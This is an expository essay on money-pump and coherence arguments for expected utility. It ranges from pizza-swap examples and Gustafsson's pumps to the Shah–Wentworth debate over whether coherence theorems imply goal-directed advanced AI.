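# What counts as a resource in money-pump and coherence arguments for utility

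## What is a money pump, and what is it meant to show?

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with less than it could have kept by refusing them all. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person or a computer program. Decision theorists use money pumps to argue that some patterns of preference are irrational. Their larger aim is to show that a rational agent chooses as though it were maximizing a single numerical score, called utility.

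The same arguments come up in AI safety. Arbital is a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment. Its entry *Coherence theorems* predicts that a very advanced AI will probably look to humans as if it had a consistent utility function, once its development has removed every self-defeating habit that humans could spot.

A money pump requires something that the agent can lose. In most examples this is money, and writers assume without argument that the agent would rather keep it. How much a money pump proves depends a good deal on that assumption.

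### The pizza cycle

A diner has a slice of anchovy pizza. She would pay $1 to swap anchovy for pepperoni, $1 to swap pepperoni for mushroom, and $1 to swap mushroom for anchovy. A waiter offers her the three swaps in that order, and she accepts each one. She ends up with a slice of anchovy pizza again but is $3 poorer, and the waiter can offer her the same swaps again.

A person prefers one option to another if she ranks it as more desirable, as the diner ranks pepperoni above anchovy, and is indifferent if she ranks them as equally desirable, as she might two slices of the same pizza. The waiter knows the diner's tastes only from her choices. She took pepperoni when she could have kept anchovy, so he infers that she prefers pepperoni. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most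 philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, not the choice itself.

Taking all three swaps is a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available plan does better in at least one respect or circumstance and worse in none. Here, refusing every swap would have left the diner with the same slice and $3 more. The loss need not be in money. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction to the subject with AI in mind, gives an example with fruit. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than she started with. That is a loss if she likes apples at all, whatever an orange is worth to her.

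### From no cycle to a utility function

What would the diner have to be like for the waiter to get nowhere? Two conditions are enough.

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an agent who may be unable to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. If preferences are just choices, they are automatically complete, because an agent who is offered two options and must take one will always choose. But if preferences are judgements, they can be incomplete, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness.

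An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. For example, if her preferences are transitive and she prefers mushroom pizza to pepperoni and pepperoni to anchovy, she also prefers mushroom to anchovy.

Suppose the diner has a definite preference between each pair of the three toppings, and her preferences contain no cycle. If we start with any topping and keep moving to one she prefers, we can never return to a topping we have left, so we soon reach one she prefers to both others. We put that topping at the top of a list and repeat with the other two, which gives a ranking. If we number the toppings 1, 2 and 3 from the bottom up, the numbers are a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher one. This diner pays only to move up the list, so no series of trades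 she pays for can return her to the topping she started with.

The cyclic diner cannot have such a function over toppings. Pepperoni would need a higher number than anchovy, mushroom a higher number than pepperoni, and anchovy a higher number than mushroom, so anchovy's number would have to be higher than itself. Three toppings make three pairs, which allow eight possible patterns of strict preference. Six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction.

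For any finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Indifference must be transitive too, because an agent can also be pumped through swaps between items he values equally. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, considered a man who finds each item in a long row equal in value to its neighbour, yet thinks the first better than the last. He would exchange the first for the last through a series of swaps that each seem equal to him, and end up with an item he thinks is worse.

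### An agent that looks ahead

The waiter's scheme works best on a diner who doesn't see it coming, which is a weakness because losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, requires the argument to describe a situation in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it is otherwise rational and knew from the start which offers it would face.

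Suppose the diner knows the whole plan, and that refusing any offer ends the trading. She can reason backwards from the third offer. She would be holding mushroom then and would pay for anchovy, so accepting the second offer means finishing with anchovy, $3 down. She would rather keep pepperoni, $1 down, so she will refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore gets her pepperoni for $1. She accepts it and then stops trading. The pump fails because she has paid for only one upgrade, which she wanted.

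Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. In the pizza example, the diner again holds anchovy, and the waiter first offers to let her keep it for $1, with no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer a free swap to mushroom, and if she refuses that too, a free swap to pepperoni. She would accept the last offer because she prefers pepperoni to anchovy. The middle offer is therefore a choice between mushroom and pepperoni, and she would take mushroom. That makes the first offer a choice between keeping anchovy for $1 and getting mushroom for free. She is willing to pay $1 to have anchovy instead of mushroom, so she pays, although she could have kept the slice for nothing by refusing all three offers.

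Gustafsson accepts that paying the dollar is sensible, given what she can predict about her own later choices. He criticizes the preferences that made it sensible. A diner could also escape the pump by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and then sticking to that plan against her own later preferences. Gustafsson argues against this escape too, but it is a more serious challenge because he assumes in his pumps that an agent decides at each point by looking only at what it can still get.

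### Adding chance

A ranking of toppings isn't enough to rank gambles over them. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent the ranking, and so do 1, 2 and 100, but averages depend on which numbers are used. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares two fifty-fifty gambles, one between options numbered 2 and 4, which averages 3, and one between options numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Relabeling the best option 10 instead of 5 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

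Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, solved this by using gambles to measure how far apart the options are. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, the gamble's expected utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok also has utility 3/4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but the ratios between the gaps stay the same on any such scale (with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has 4). An agent maximizes expected utility if it always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

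Agents of that kind satisfy continuity and independence as well as completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that, since Bangkok ranks between the other two cities, some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok. A traveller who would refuse the gamble at any risk of Amsterdam, even one in a billion, violates continuity. Independence requires that adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options does not change which one she prefers. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she should also prefer a coin toss for Cardiff or nothing to a coin toss for Bangkok or nothing.

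People readily violate independence. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a slightly adapted version of the Allais paradox, a well-known experiment. Most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. But the second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin is tossed beforehand and heads means no prize.

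A pump for someone with both preferences uses a switch that starts at the $1 million option. Before the toss, he pays a penny to move it to the $5 million option. If the coin comes up tails, he faces the first choice, now wants the certain million, and pays another penny to move the switch back. He has then spent two cents to end up with the option he started with. If the coin comes up heads, he wins nothing wherever the switch is set, and he has lost a penny. He would do better in both cases by leaving the switch alone, so this strategy too is dominated.

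### Two kinds of result

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over gambles are complete, transitive, continuous and independent, then the agent ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. This is a representation theorem. Andrews (2026) gives the general form of such theorems in *Revealed Rationality*: behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if a well-defined objective can rationalize it. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) similarly describes assuming something about preferences and then proving that expected utility maximization can represent them.

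A representation theorem shows, without reference to any loss of money, that an agent has a utility function if it satisfies certain axioms. It doesn't show why an agent should satisfy them. Coherence arguments, including money pumps, are meant to supply the reason by showing that an agent which violates an axiom will follow a dominated strategy. Together, the theorem and these arguments are meant to show that an agent which does not throw things away has a utility function. Gustafsson's book argues for the axioms one at a time. He claims compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something that is almost a money pump for continuity.

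The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is easy to confuse with a money-pump argument, partly because of the term "coherence theorem". Arbital defines coherence theorems as results of the form "be consistent in way X, or else suffer penalty Y", and includes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem among them, though the theorem as Arbital states it contains no penalty. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that no theorem shows what writers on AI safety have often claimed, that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Some of this disagreement is about terminology, but the objection is right that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem cannot show that anyone loses anything without a separate argument about trades.

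### Where the argument came from

An early version of the idea concerned beliefs. Ramsey remarked in 1926 that if someone's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, a cunning bettor can offer them a set of bets on which they lose money whatever happens. Philosophers now call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Suppose a man thinks a coin is 60% likely to land heads and 70% likely to land tails. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on tails, so he spends $1.30 and gets back $1.

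The money pump for preferences appeared in 1955 in the paper by Davidson and colleagues, who credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. In their example, Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He values one step up in rank more than $500, but he values $1,000 more than two steps. The department head sells him the move from assistant to associate professor for $25, then the move from associate to full professor for another $25. The department head then remembers that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor, and that he could arrange that move too. Edwards, Lindman and Phillips introduced the name "money pump" in a paper ten years later.

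Gustafsson doubts that Davidson and colleagues meant the story to show that Mr. S. pays for what he could have kept for free. The argument they spelled out doesn't involve money. They wrote that a rational choice is one where the chooser prefers no other option to the one chosen. Mr. S. can't make such a choice, because whichever post he takes, he would prefer one of the others.

That is a good reason to worry about a person who has to pick one of three jobs. It is a weaker reason to worry about the diner, who gets one swap at a time and never has to choose from the whole menu. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) add that intransitive choosers risk being manipulated by whoever controls the agenda, as well as being money-pumped. Yet manipulation only harms the diner if it leads to an outcome she would have done better to avoid.

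If the waiter stops charging for swaps, the diner goes from anchovy to pepperoni to mushroom and back to anchovy, pleased with each swap, and ends with the slice and the money she started with. Refusing every swap would have left her no better off. One participant in *a confusion about preference orderings*, a LessWrong discussion, goes further and holds that an agent content to go round the cycle forever may just like that history of the world, and so could be rational even while paying for every lap. Gustafsson thinks cyclic preferences are irrational, but he sees no special tie between money and rationality. In his view, an agent that doesn't prefer having more money does nothing irrational when it freely loses some. This raises the question of what would be wrong with going round the cycle for free.

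## What must money be like for the pump to work?

The diner loses nothing by completing the cycle of swaps for free, so the waiter has to charge for the swaps to show a loss. Even then, the $3 the diner paid is a loss only if money has certain properties, which are easy to overlook because ordinary money usually has them.

John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents for AI alignment researchers, named two of these properties in 2022. More money is better, all else equal, and money adds up across decisions, so a diner who pays $1 for pepperoni and then $1 for mushroom has spent $2. He called a good with both properties a "measuring stick of utility", since on a real measuring stick bigger numbers mean greater distances, and distances along a straight line add up. We can call such a good a resource if an observer picks it out before inferring what the agent prefers. The observer can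 then infer those preferences from what the agent spends.

The pizza pump needs three more conditions. The amount the diner will pay for a swap must not depend on how much money she has or has already spent. The money must be hers to keep or give up. It must come in units small enough for the waiter to charge a price she will accept.

### How the pump fails without each condition

Suppose the diner's purse is full of foreign coins that she wants to get rid of, and the waiter charges one coin per swap. After three swaps she has her anchovy slice and three fewer coins, and she is better off than if she had refused. Someone who assumed that she wanted the coins would wrongly conclude that the waiter had exploited her. One reader of Wentworth's post proposed the weaker condition that more of the good should never be worse, but this isn't quite enough. A diner who has $1,000 and doesn't care about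 anything above $100 meets that condition, yet she loses nothing she values by paying $3.

The good can be something other than money, like Alice's apples. Gustafsson only requires the agent to end up with a soured version of what it started with, meaning one that is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and the same in every other respect. He writes A− for a soured version of option A. For a diner who likes pizza, an anchovy slice with a bite missing is a soured version of the whole slice.

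If the pump involves several payments, the total price has to be the sum of the prices of the individual swaps. Suppose the restaurant has a promotion in which one swap costs $1, two cost $2 and three are free. Each swap costs $1 on its own, but the three swaps that take the diner from anchovy back to anchovy cost her nothing.

The condition about willingness to pay matters when the waiter infers a cycle from swaps made on separate occasions. Suppose that when a diner has about $10, she will pay $1 to swap anchovy for pepperoni and $1 to swap pepperoni for mushroom. When she has about $100, she prefers anchovy to mushroom and will pay $1 to swap back. A waiter who sees the three swaps on different evenings may mistake them for a cycle he can exploit, but if she comes in with $10, she will pay for two swaps and stop at mushroom with $8. Her preferences contain no cycle at either amount of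 money.

A payment is a loss only if it takes something out of the payer's control. If the diner and the waiter are married and keep their money in one account, she can pay him all evening without changing the balance. Paying in recipes wouldn't work either, because she still knows a recipe after telling it to him. Another reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that a resource in an enemy's hands makes an agent worse off, so "more is better" can only hold for resources that the agent controls. If the waiter were bidding against the diner for a house, for example, each dollar she paid him would leave her with less to bid and him with more. An observer therefore has to know what belongs to the agent before counting it, which may be hard when the agent has no clear boundary.

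Finally, suppose the diner would pay up to $2 for each swap, but the waiter only takes $50 notes and gives no change. She refuses every offer, even though her preferences are still cyclic. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that an agent who strictly prefers one option to another would also prefer some slightly soured version of the first option to the second, so there is always some price the agent would pay. Without this assumption, an agent could have any strict preferences and still avoid every pump by refusing to pay.

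The assumption is awkward for an agent that cares only about whole units of something, such as cents. A lottery can help. Instead of charging the diner a $50 note, the waiter can charge her a one in a hundred chance of losing one, which costs her 50 cents on average. If she accepts, the waiter risks nothing and will sometimes get a note. The exploitation is then only probable, and the argument requires a further assumption about how she values small chances.

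### Does every dollar have to be worth the same?

Wentworth's readers disagreed about whether utility must be proportional to the amount of the good used as a measuring stick. One thought it must, so that twice as much of the good is always worth twice as much. Another replied that people value money closer to logarithmically, so going from $100 to $200 would be worth about as much to them as going from $1,000 to $2,000. On this second view, the agent only needs to be able to exchange the good for things it wants and never prefer to have less of it.

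The waiter can exploit cyclic preferences even if value isn't linear in money. A diner who started with $100 ends up with the same slice and $97, so she is worse off as long as she prefers more money to less. How value changes with money affects only how much worse off she is, which matters to anyone who wants to use dollars as units of utility.

If she values money logarithmically, her prices don't strictly meet the condition of staying the same, because they depend on how much money she has. If she would pay $1 for pepperoni when she has $100, she would pay $10 for it when she has $1,000. But a round of the pizza pump takes only $3 from her, so her prices will hardly change during it.

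### Prices around a loop

If trades can involve money, the waiter can also profit from diners whose preferences contain no cycle. Suppose a second diner will pay $1 to swap anchovy for pepperoni and $2 to swap pepperoni for mushroom, and will swap mushroom back to anchovy if the waiter pays her $2. She ranks mushroom first, pepperoni second and anchovy last, and every swap fits this ranking, because she pays to move up and must be paid to move down. But after all three swaps she is holding anchovy again, and she has paid $3 and received only $2, so each round costs her $1.

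Her ranking is fine and her prices are not. A general result covers both her and the first diner. Let p(i, j) be the price at which an agent will swap option i for option j, with a negative number if the agent receives money. For any finite set of options, there is a function u, which gives each option a value in dollars, such that

u(j) − u(i) ≥ p(i, j)

for every swap the agent accepts, exactly when no cycle of accepted swaps has a positive total price. The inequality means that the agent never pays more for a swap than the difference in value between the two options.

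One half of the proof is short. Suppose there is such a function, and add up the inequalities around a cycle. For anchovy, pepperoni and mushroom this gives

[u(P) − u(A)] + [u(M) − u(P)] + [u(A) − u(M)] ≥ total price.

Every value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left side is zero and the total price can't be positive. The same cancellation happens in a cycle of any length.

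For the other half, suppose that no cycle has a positive total price. For each option i, let u(i) be the highest total price of any chain of accepted swaps that ends at i, including the chain with no swaps, whose total is 0. A highest total exists because going round a loop never raises the total, so we need to consider only the chains that visit each option at most once, and there are finitely many of those. Now take any accepted swap from i to j, with price p(i, j), and add it to a chain that ends at i and has total u(i). The new chain ends at j and has total u(i) + p(i, j). Since u(j) is the highest total of any chain that ends at j, it is at least u(i) + p(i, j), which is the inequality we wanted.

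For the second diner, the first two swaps require mushroom to be worth at least $3 more than anchovy, but accepting $2 to go back requires it to be worth at most $2 more. No utility function can satisfy both conditions. If she asked for $3 to go back, her payments would sum to zero, and the construction in the proof would give anchovy 0, pepperoni 1 and mushroom 3. If she asked for $4, she would also be safe from the pump, but the waiter would know less about her values, because her choices would fit 0, 2 and 4 as well as 0, 1 and 3.

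The result is well known in the mathematics of networks, where Thomas states it in terms of costs. Suppose every link in a network has a cost, which may be negative. We can assign each point a number, called a potential, so that each link's cost plus the potential at its start minus the potential at its end is never negative, exactly when no cycle has a negative total cost. The version for trades follows if we count what the agent pays as a negative cost and let u be the negative of the potential.

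A cycle of strict preferences is a special case. If money is finely divisible, an agent that strictly prefers each topping to the one before will pay something for each swap, so the prices around the cycle can't add up to zero. If an agent makes every swap for free but won't pay a cent for any of them, the prices do add up to zero, and a function that gives all three toppings the same value fits them. Measured in money, this agent is indifferent between the toppings, so there is nothing wrong with its cycling among them.

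The second diner's case also shows why we must be able to add up the amounts. Suppose she paid a bread roll for the first swap and a glass of wine for the second, and received a coffee for the third. The waiter couldn't tell whether she had lost overall unless he already knew how she valued rolls, wine and coffee.

### Schick's objection

The theorem assumes that each price stays fixed, however much the diner has already spent. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that an agent may value a trade differently after making earlier ones. A diner who would pay $1 for any one of the swaps might reconsider after paying for two, because the third dollar may matter more to her than the first did. If she refuses the third swap, the waiter can't complete the round.

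The same objection applies to Dutch books, the sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt 1993) gives an example in which the change of mind is reasonable. A traveller has $2. The bus home costs $1, and a taxi, which he would prefer, costs $6. He is willing to risk $1 to win $6 if a die lands on six, because if he loses he can still take the bus. He would also accept the same bet on a five by itself. But he won't take both bets, because if he lost both he would have to walk. So the value of the money to him doesn't add up the way the dollar amounts do.

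Armendt still defends the Dutch book argument. He says it was always about what a person believes at a single moment. Placing bets takes time, but the bets only dramatize an existing fault, giving the same thing two different values at once. So it doesn't matter if someone changes his valuations after placing a bet. This answers the case of the diner who has second thoughts partway through, but not that of the traveller, who can see before placing any bet that he wants either bet but not both.

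Armendt says that dollars are a poor measure of what the traveller stands to lose, since if he loses $2 he also has to walk home. Armendt suggests stating the bets in quantities of value instead. This may be a fair defence of Dutch books, but it is less helpful for using money to find out what an agent values, because it requires a measure of value other than money.

Armendt also argues that the usual reason for refusing the pair of bets would be a reason to reject the betting set-up from the start. If a person refuses because losing twice is more than twice as bad as losing once, he should also refuse to double a single bet and risk $2 to win $12. But the set-up assumes that the odds he accepts don't depend on the size of the stakes. Armendt admits that this argument isn't a proof. It also leaves out the opposite case, in which someone will pay more for one broad insurance policy than for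 two narrow policies that together cover the same risks.

The waiter has two simpler remedies. He can charge a cent instead of a dollar. Losing two cents is unlikely to change how much the diner values a third, unless she needs that exact cent for something like bus fare. Schick accepted that any payment for something the agent could have kept for free would be enough. The waiter can also use Gustafsson's rearranged pump, in which the diner pays once, at the first offer, and the later swaps would have been free. She has no earlier losses to consider when she pays, so Schick's point about the third dollar doesn't apply.

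Steady prices matter more if the pump is meant to extract a large sum. Gustafsson extends his pump so that the agent pays over $1,000,000 for something it could have kept for free, but he has to assume that the agent's preferences stay the same when all the options become slightly better by the same amount of money.

The diner could still escape the pump if her taste in toppings depended on what she had already traded or refused. One assumption behind money pumps, according to the first commenter on *a confusion about preference orderings*, is that past trades don't affect whether the agent now wants to trade mushroom for a slightly worse anchovy slice. Gustafsson replies that a lost opportunity is a sunk cost. A diner who holds mushroom and can no longer have anchovy for free has no reason to care that she once could, so she should pay for it if she prefers it. He acknowledges that this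 limits what a rational agent may care about, which a purely formal theory of choice would not do.

### An agent that counts its purse

The essay that opens *a confusion about preference orderings* raises another objection to the pump. If the diner cares about money, "anchovy" doesn't fully describe her situation. She starts at anchovy with $10, moves to pepperoni with $9 and mushroom with $8, and ends at anchovy with $7, which is worse than where she started. She could return to her original situation only if she could make $3 appear from nowhere. An agent that plans ahead can see this before the first trade and will not complete the sequence.

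The essay adds that an agent that can't plan will do badly even with ordinary preferences. Suppose it is at A, prefers C to A and A to B, and can reach C only by going through B. If it only ever moves to something it likes better, it will stay at A forever. The essay concludes that an agent follows a money pump to the end because it fails to plan, and that this failure would hurt it whether or not its preferences are cyclic.

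A diner who plans ahead would refuse the first trade if she thought that accepting it committed her to all three. If she can stop at any time, she buys pepperoni and then stops, as before. The waiter's original scheme fails in both cases.

Planning doesn't protect the diner from every scheme. Gustafsson considers a pump in which the waiter repeats any offer she refuses, makes three offers in all, and charges $1 only for the swap from mushroom to anchovy. She knows she will accept whatever he offers last. If she accepts the first offer, she can see that she will also accept the second, because accepting leads to anchovy for $1 and refusing leads to mushroom. If she refuses the first, she will end up with mushroom. She prefers anchovy for $1 to mushroom, so she accepts all three offers and pays $1 for the slice she started with.

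This calculation relies on what she would do after refusing the first offer, and by her own reasoning refusing it would be a mistake. She may doubt that she would choose well after making one mistake. Gustafsson therefore prefers the pump in which she pays at the first offer and the trading ends. For that pump, he needs to assume only that she is rational, and trusts herself to be, as long as she has made no irrational choice.

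Taking her money into account doesn't protect her from that pump, because she prefers anchovy with $9 to mushroom with $10. She pays because she looks ahead to the later offers. A diner who considered each offer on its own would refuse to pay $1 for a slice she already had. She would then turn down mushroom, because she prefers anchovy, and accept the last offer, which gets her pepperoni for free.

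The essay has a stronger case that the loss depends on facts outside the agent, such as which trades are on offer and whether money can appear from nowhere. Gustafsson agrees that an agent with cyclic preferences may never meet anyone who runs his pump. He thinks this is irrelevant because an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on the situation it happens to be in, so the pump only has to be possible. His argument therefore doesn't predict that such an agent will lose money.

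An agent with cyclic preferences can still plan when it only has to compare two outcomes at a time. The diner in Gustafsson's pumps can plan because each offer leaves her with only two outcomes to compare, and she gets stuck only if she has to choose among all three toppings at once. *A confusion about preference orderings* therefore goes too far when it suggests, in a footnote, that the main problem with cyclic preferences may be that an agent can't plan with them at all, because they don't give it an overall ranking of the outcomes it could aim for.

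## Can any behaviour be called incoherent if no good is fixed in advance?

In the pumps so far, the waiter assumed before watching the diner choose that she wants to keep her dollars and that she is choosing between toppings. If he drops both assumptions and allows that she might care about anything, including the whole course of the evening, then whatever she does, he can find a utility function that she maximizes.

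He writes down the history of the evening, meaning everything that happens from the first offer to the last bite. He gives that history utility 1 and every other possible history 0. By this function, the diner who paid $3 to go round the cycle achieved the highest possible utility. Whatever she had done instead, he could have built a function for that too. The method even works for a rock, which maximizes a function that gives 1 to lying exactly where it lies. One online commenter called this the Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole.

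*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an article by the research group AI Impacts, states the general result that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

We can also construct a utility function that covers what a diner would have done if her evening had gone differently. Her policy is the rule that fixes her action after any possible history. If the function assigns one point each time she follows her policy and zero when she doesn't, every policy seems to get the maximum score by its own standard.

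This needs one correction. Suppose her policy is to accept one swap and then leave, which ends the evening and earns 2 points. She could instead accept the swap, stay when her policy is to leave, and follow the policy from then on. If that means accepting two more swaps and then leaving, she earns 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 points, which is more than her policy earns. The waiter can fix this by giving no more points after she first deviates from the policy.

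### Shah's argument and Wentworth's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction in 2018 against a common argument that a superintelligent system will avoid dominated strategies, that it will therefore look like an expected utility maximizer, and that expected utility maximizers are dangerous. Shah replied that a robot that only twitches also maximizes expected utility for some utility function. Nobody can exploit the robot, and it isn't pursuing anything.

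*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is directed at a goal. It follows that maximizing some utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts that this is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and goal-directed behaviour.

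Shah thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems, so he wasn't arguing that advanced AI would be safe. But he saw this likelihood as a fact about people that had to be argued for separately. He later wrote that coherence arguments need a further assumption, for example that there is some resource over which the agent has no terminal preferences, meaning that it doesn't care about the resource for its own sake. A diner who enjoys handing over dollars fails this condition, and so does one who wants to get rid of foreign coins.

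In the comments on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Wentworth called the claim that all behaviour can be rationalized as expected utility maximization "wildly misleading". He argued that a coherence theorem starts from a particular choice of resources and outcomes and turns it into a claim about utility. On his view, the claim is trivial if the outcomes are whole histories, but only because of that choice.

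Wentworth's example was a bacterium, *E. coli*, searching for food. It has limited energy, so he expected coherence theorems to make falsifiable predictions about it. Suppose the bacterium can reach the same food by two routes and reliably takes the one that uses more energy. It is wasting energy if we measure its behaviour in energy and food, but if we allow utility functions over whole histories, we can equally well conclude that it prefers that route.

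Shah agreed with most of this. He wrote that for a particular system it will often be obvious what counts as a limited resource, and that coherence theorems then have content. He was objecting to arguments that go from "this AI is intelligent" to "this AI is dangerous" without any details of the system. Wentworth called this a fair answer and said they were basically aligned. He also accepted that coherence theorems don't rule out an AI that is merely a useful tool. But he still thought Shah's essay had led many readers to believe that coherence arguments were much harder to apply to real systems than they are.

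In a separate exchange, a critic told Shah that a coherence argument already specifies what the agent is coherent over, so no assumption is missing. Shah replied that specifying it is an assumption, and thought they were only arguing about the meaning of that word. Shah's usage seems more helpful for predicting what an agent will do, because a correct prediction requires the right choice of outcomes. Yudkowsky, who wrote *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, has since argued that training would remove an AI's preferences for going round in circles, but that is a claim about training and not part of any coherence theorem.

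### What the agent would have done

Wentworth also pointed out that the trivial function works less well when we know what a system would do in other circumstances, and that we can often find this out. Shah agreed that utility maximization isn't an empty claim in that case.

In the pizza example, a function that gives 1 to a single history can't predict what the diner would do if the waiter had opened with a different offer, because every history still open to her would then score 0. If the waiter sees only one choice, such as pepperoni over anchovy, some ranking of the toppings will always fit it. If he knows what she would choose from each of the three pairs, he can test whether any ranking fits. Of the eight possible patterns of strict preference, two are cycles, which fit no utility function over toppings.

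But the test works only if he counts toppings as the outcomes. Suppose he treats "mushroom when the alternative was pepperoni" and "mushroom when the alternative was anchovy" as two different outcomes. Then there are six outcomes instead of three, and each appears in only one comparison, so all eight patterns fit a utility function, including both cycles. The points for following a policy work the same way, since they depend on the action and everything that came before it. Knowing about other circumstances therefore helps only an observer who has already limited what an outcome can include.

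One reason to limit it is that a utility function is useful when it is shorter than the list of choices it summarizes. A hundred toppings make 4,950 pairs, and a utility function replaces the 4,950 answers with 100 numbers. The trivial function saves nothing, because writing it down requires already knowing what the agent does. Some participants in these debates would therefore keep utility functions over histories but expect capable agents to have simple ones. That expectation has content and doesn't depend on any resource, but it is a separate hypothesis that the money pump doesn't support.

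### Alice's fruit again

An observer can also go wrong with ordinary outcomes if he assumes the wrong good. Alice, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, seemed to lose three apples through her trades. The last commenter on the essay suggested that she might dislike fruit. If an apple is worth −2 to her and an orange −7, her holdings have these values:

| Holding | Value of apples | Value of oranges | Total |
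|---|---|---|---|
| 8 apples, 1 orange | −16 | −7 | −23 |
| 0 apples, 3 oranges | 0 | −21 | −21 |
| 2 apples, 2 oranges | −4 | −14 | −18 |
| 5 apples, 1 orange | −10 | −7 | −17 |

Every trade leaves her better off.

Let a be the value of an apple to Alice and o the value of an orange. She first gave 8 apples for 2 oranges, which is an improvement if o > 4a. She then gave an orange for 2 apples and another for 3, which are improvements if o < 2a and o < 3a. If apples are good, o can't be both more than 4a and less than 2a. If apples are bad, all three conditions hold as long as an orange is between three and four times as bad as an apple. So the trades show only that Alice either made a mistake or dislikes apples. The essay rules out the second possibility by assuming that apples have some positive value to her.

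The observer might be able to check that assumption by watching whether Alice throws fruit away. If she dislikes all fruit, she would rather have none, so she should throw it away when she can. If she keeps it, she probably doesn't dislike it. But this inference also assumes that throwing fruit away is easy and doesn't bother her.

Said Achmiz, another commenter on the essay, asked whether the loss is bad by Alice's own preferences. If her preferences are cyclic, she has no utility function, so she has no utility to lose. He wrote that her strategy is dominated in fruit but can't be dominated in utility. A third commenter imagined a helpful observer who rearranges the commenter's trades so that he ends up with three apples instead of two, but the apples now have worms. The observer considers this a clear improvement because he counts only fruit.

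### Broome and Sen

The worms raise the older philosophical problem of how finely to distinguish outcomes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks may depend on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. She could take the wood one day and the bricks the next without changing her mind about anything.

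John Broome discussed a harder case in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering. His preferences seem to form a cycle, but Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. There are then four outcomes instead of three, and his preferences among them don't form a cycle.

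If we always accept this kind of reply, nobody's preferences are ever intransitive. Broome's solution was to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may well pass this test, since cowardice seems a reasonable thing to care about. A diner who said that mushroom pizza is a different thing on Tuesdays would probably fail it. But this solution makes the transitivity requirement depend on a prior judgement about which preferences are reasonable. Someone who thinks there are no rational standards for what people should want can't make that judgement, and so can't call anyone's preferences cyclic. Gustafsson relies on a judgement of this kind when he treats a lost opportunity as a sunk cost that a rational diner will ignore.

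In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Amartya Sen argued that choices can't contradict each other the way two statements can. A dinner guest may politely leave the last apple in the basket and take nothing, although he would have taken an apple if there had been two. If we don't know he is being polite, his choices look inconsistent, because adding a second apple makes him switch from nothing to the first one. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or manners.

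The money pump doesn't refute Sen, because the dollars are one of those outside things. But they don't fully meet his requirement, because the outside thing also has to be the right one. An observer who assumes that the guest wants as much fruit as possible will mistake good manners for an error.

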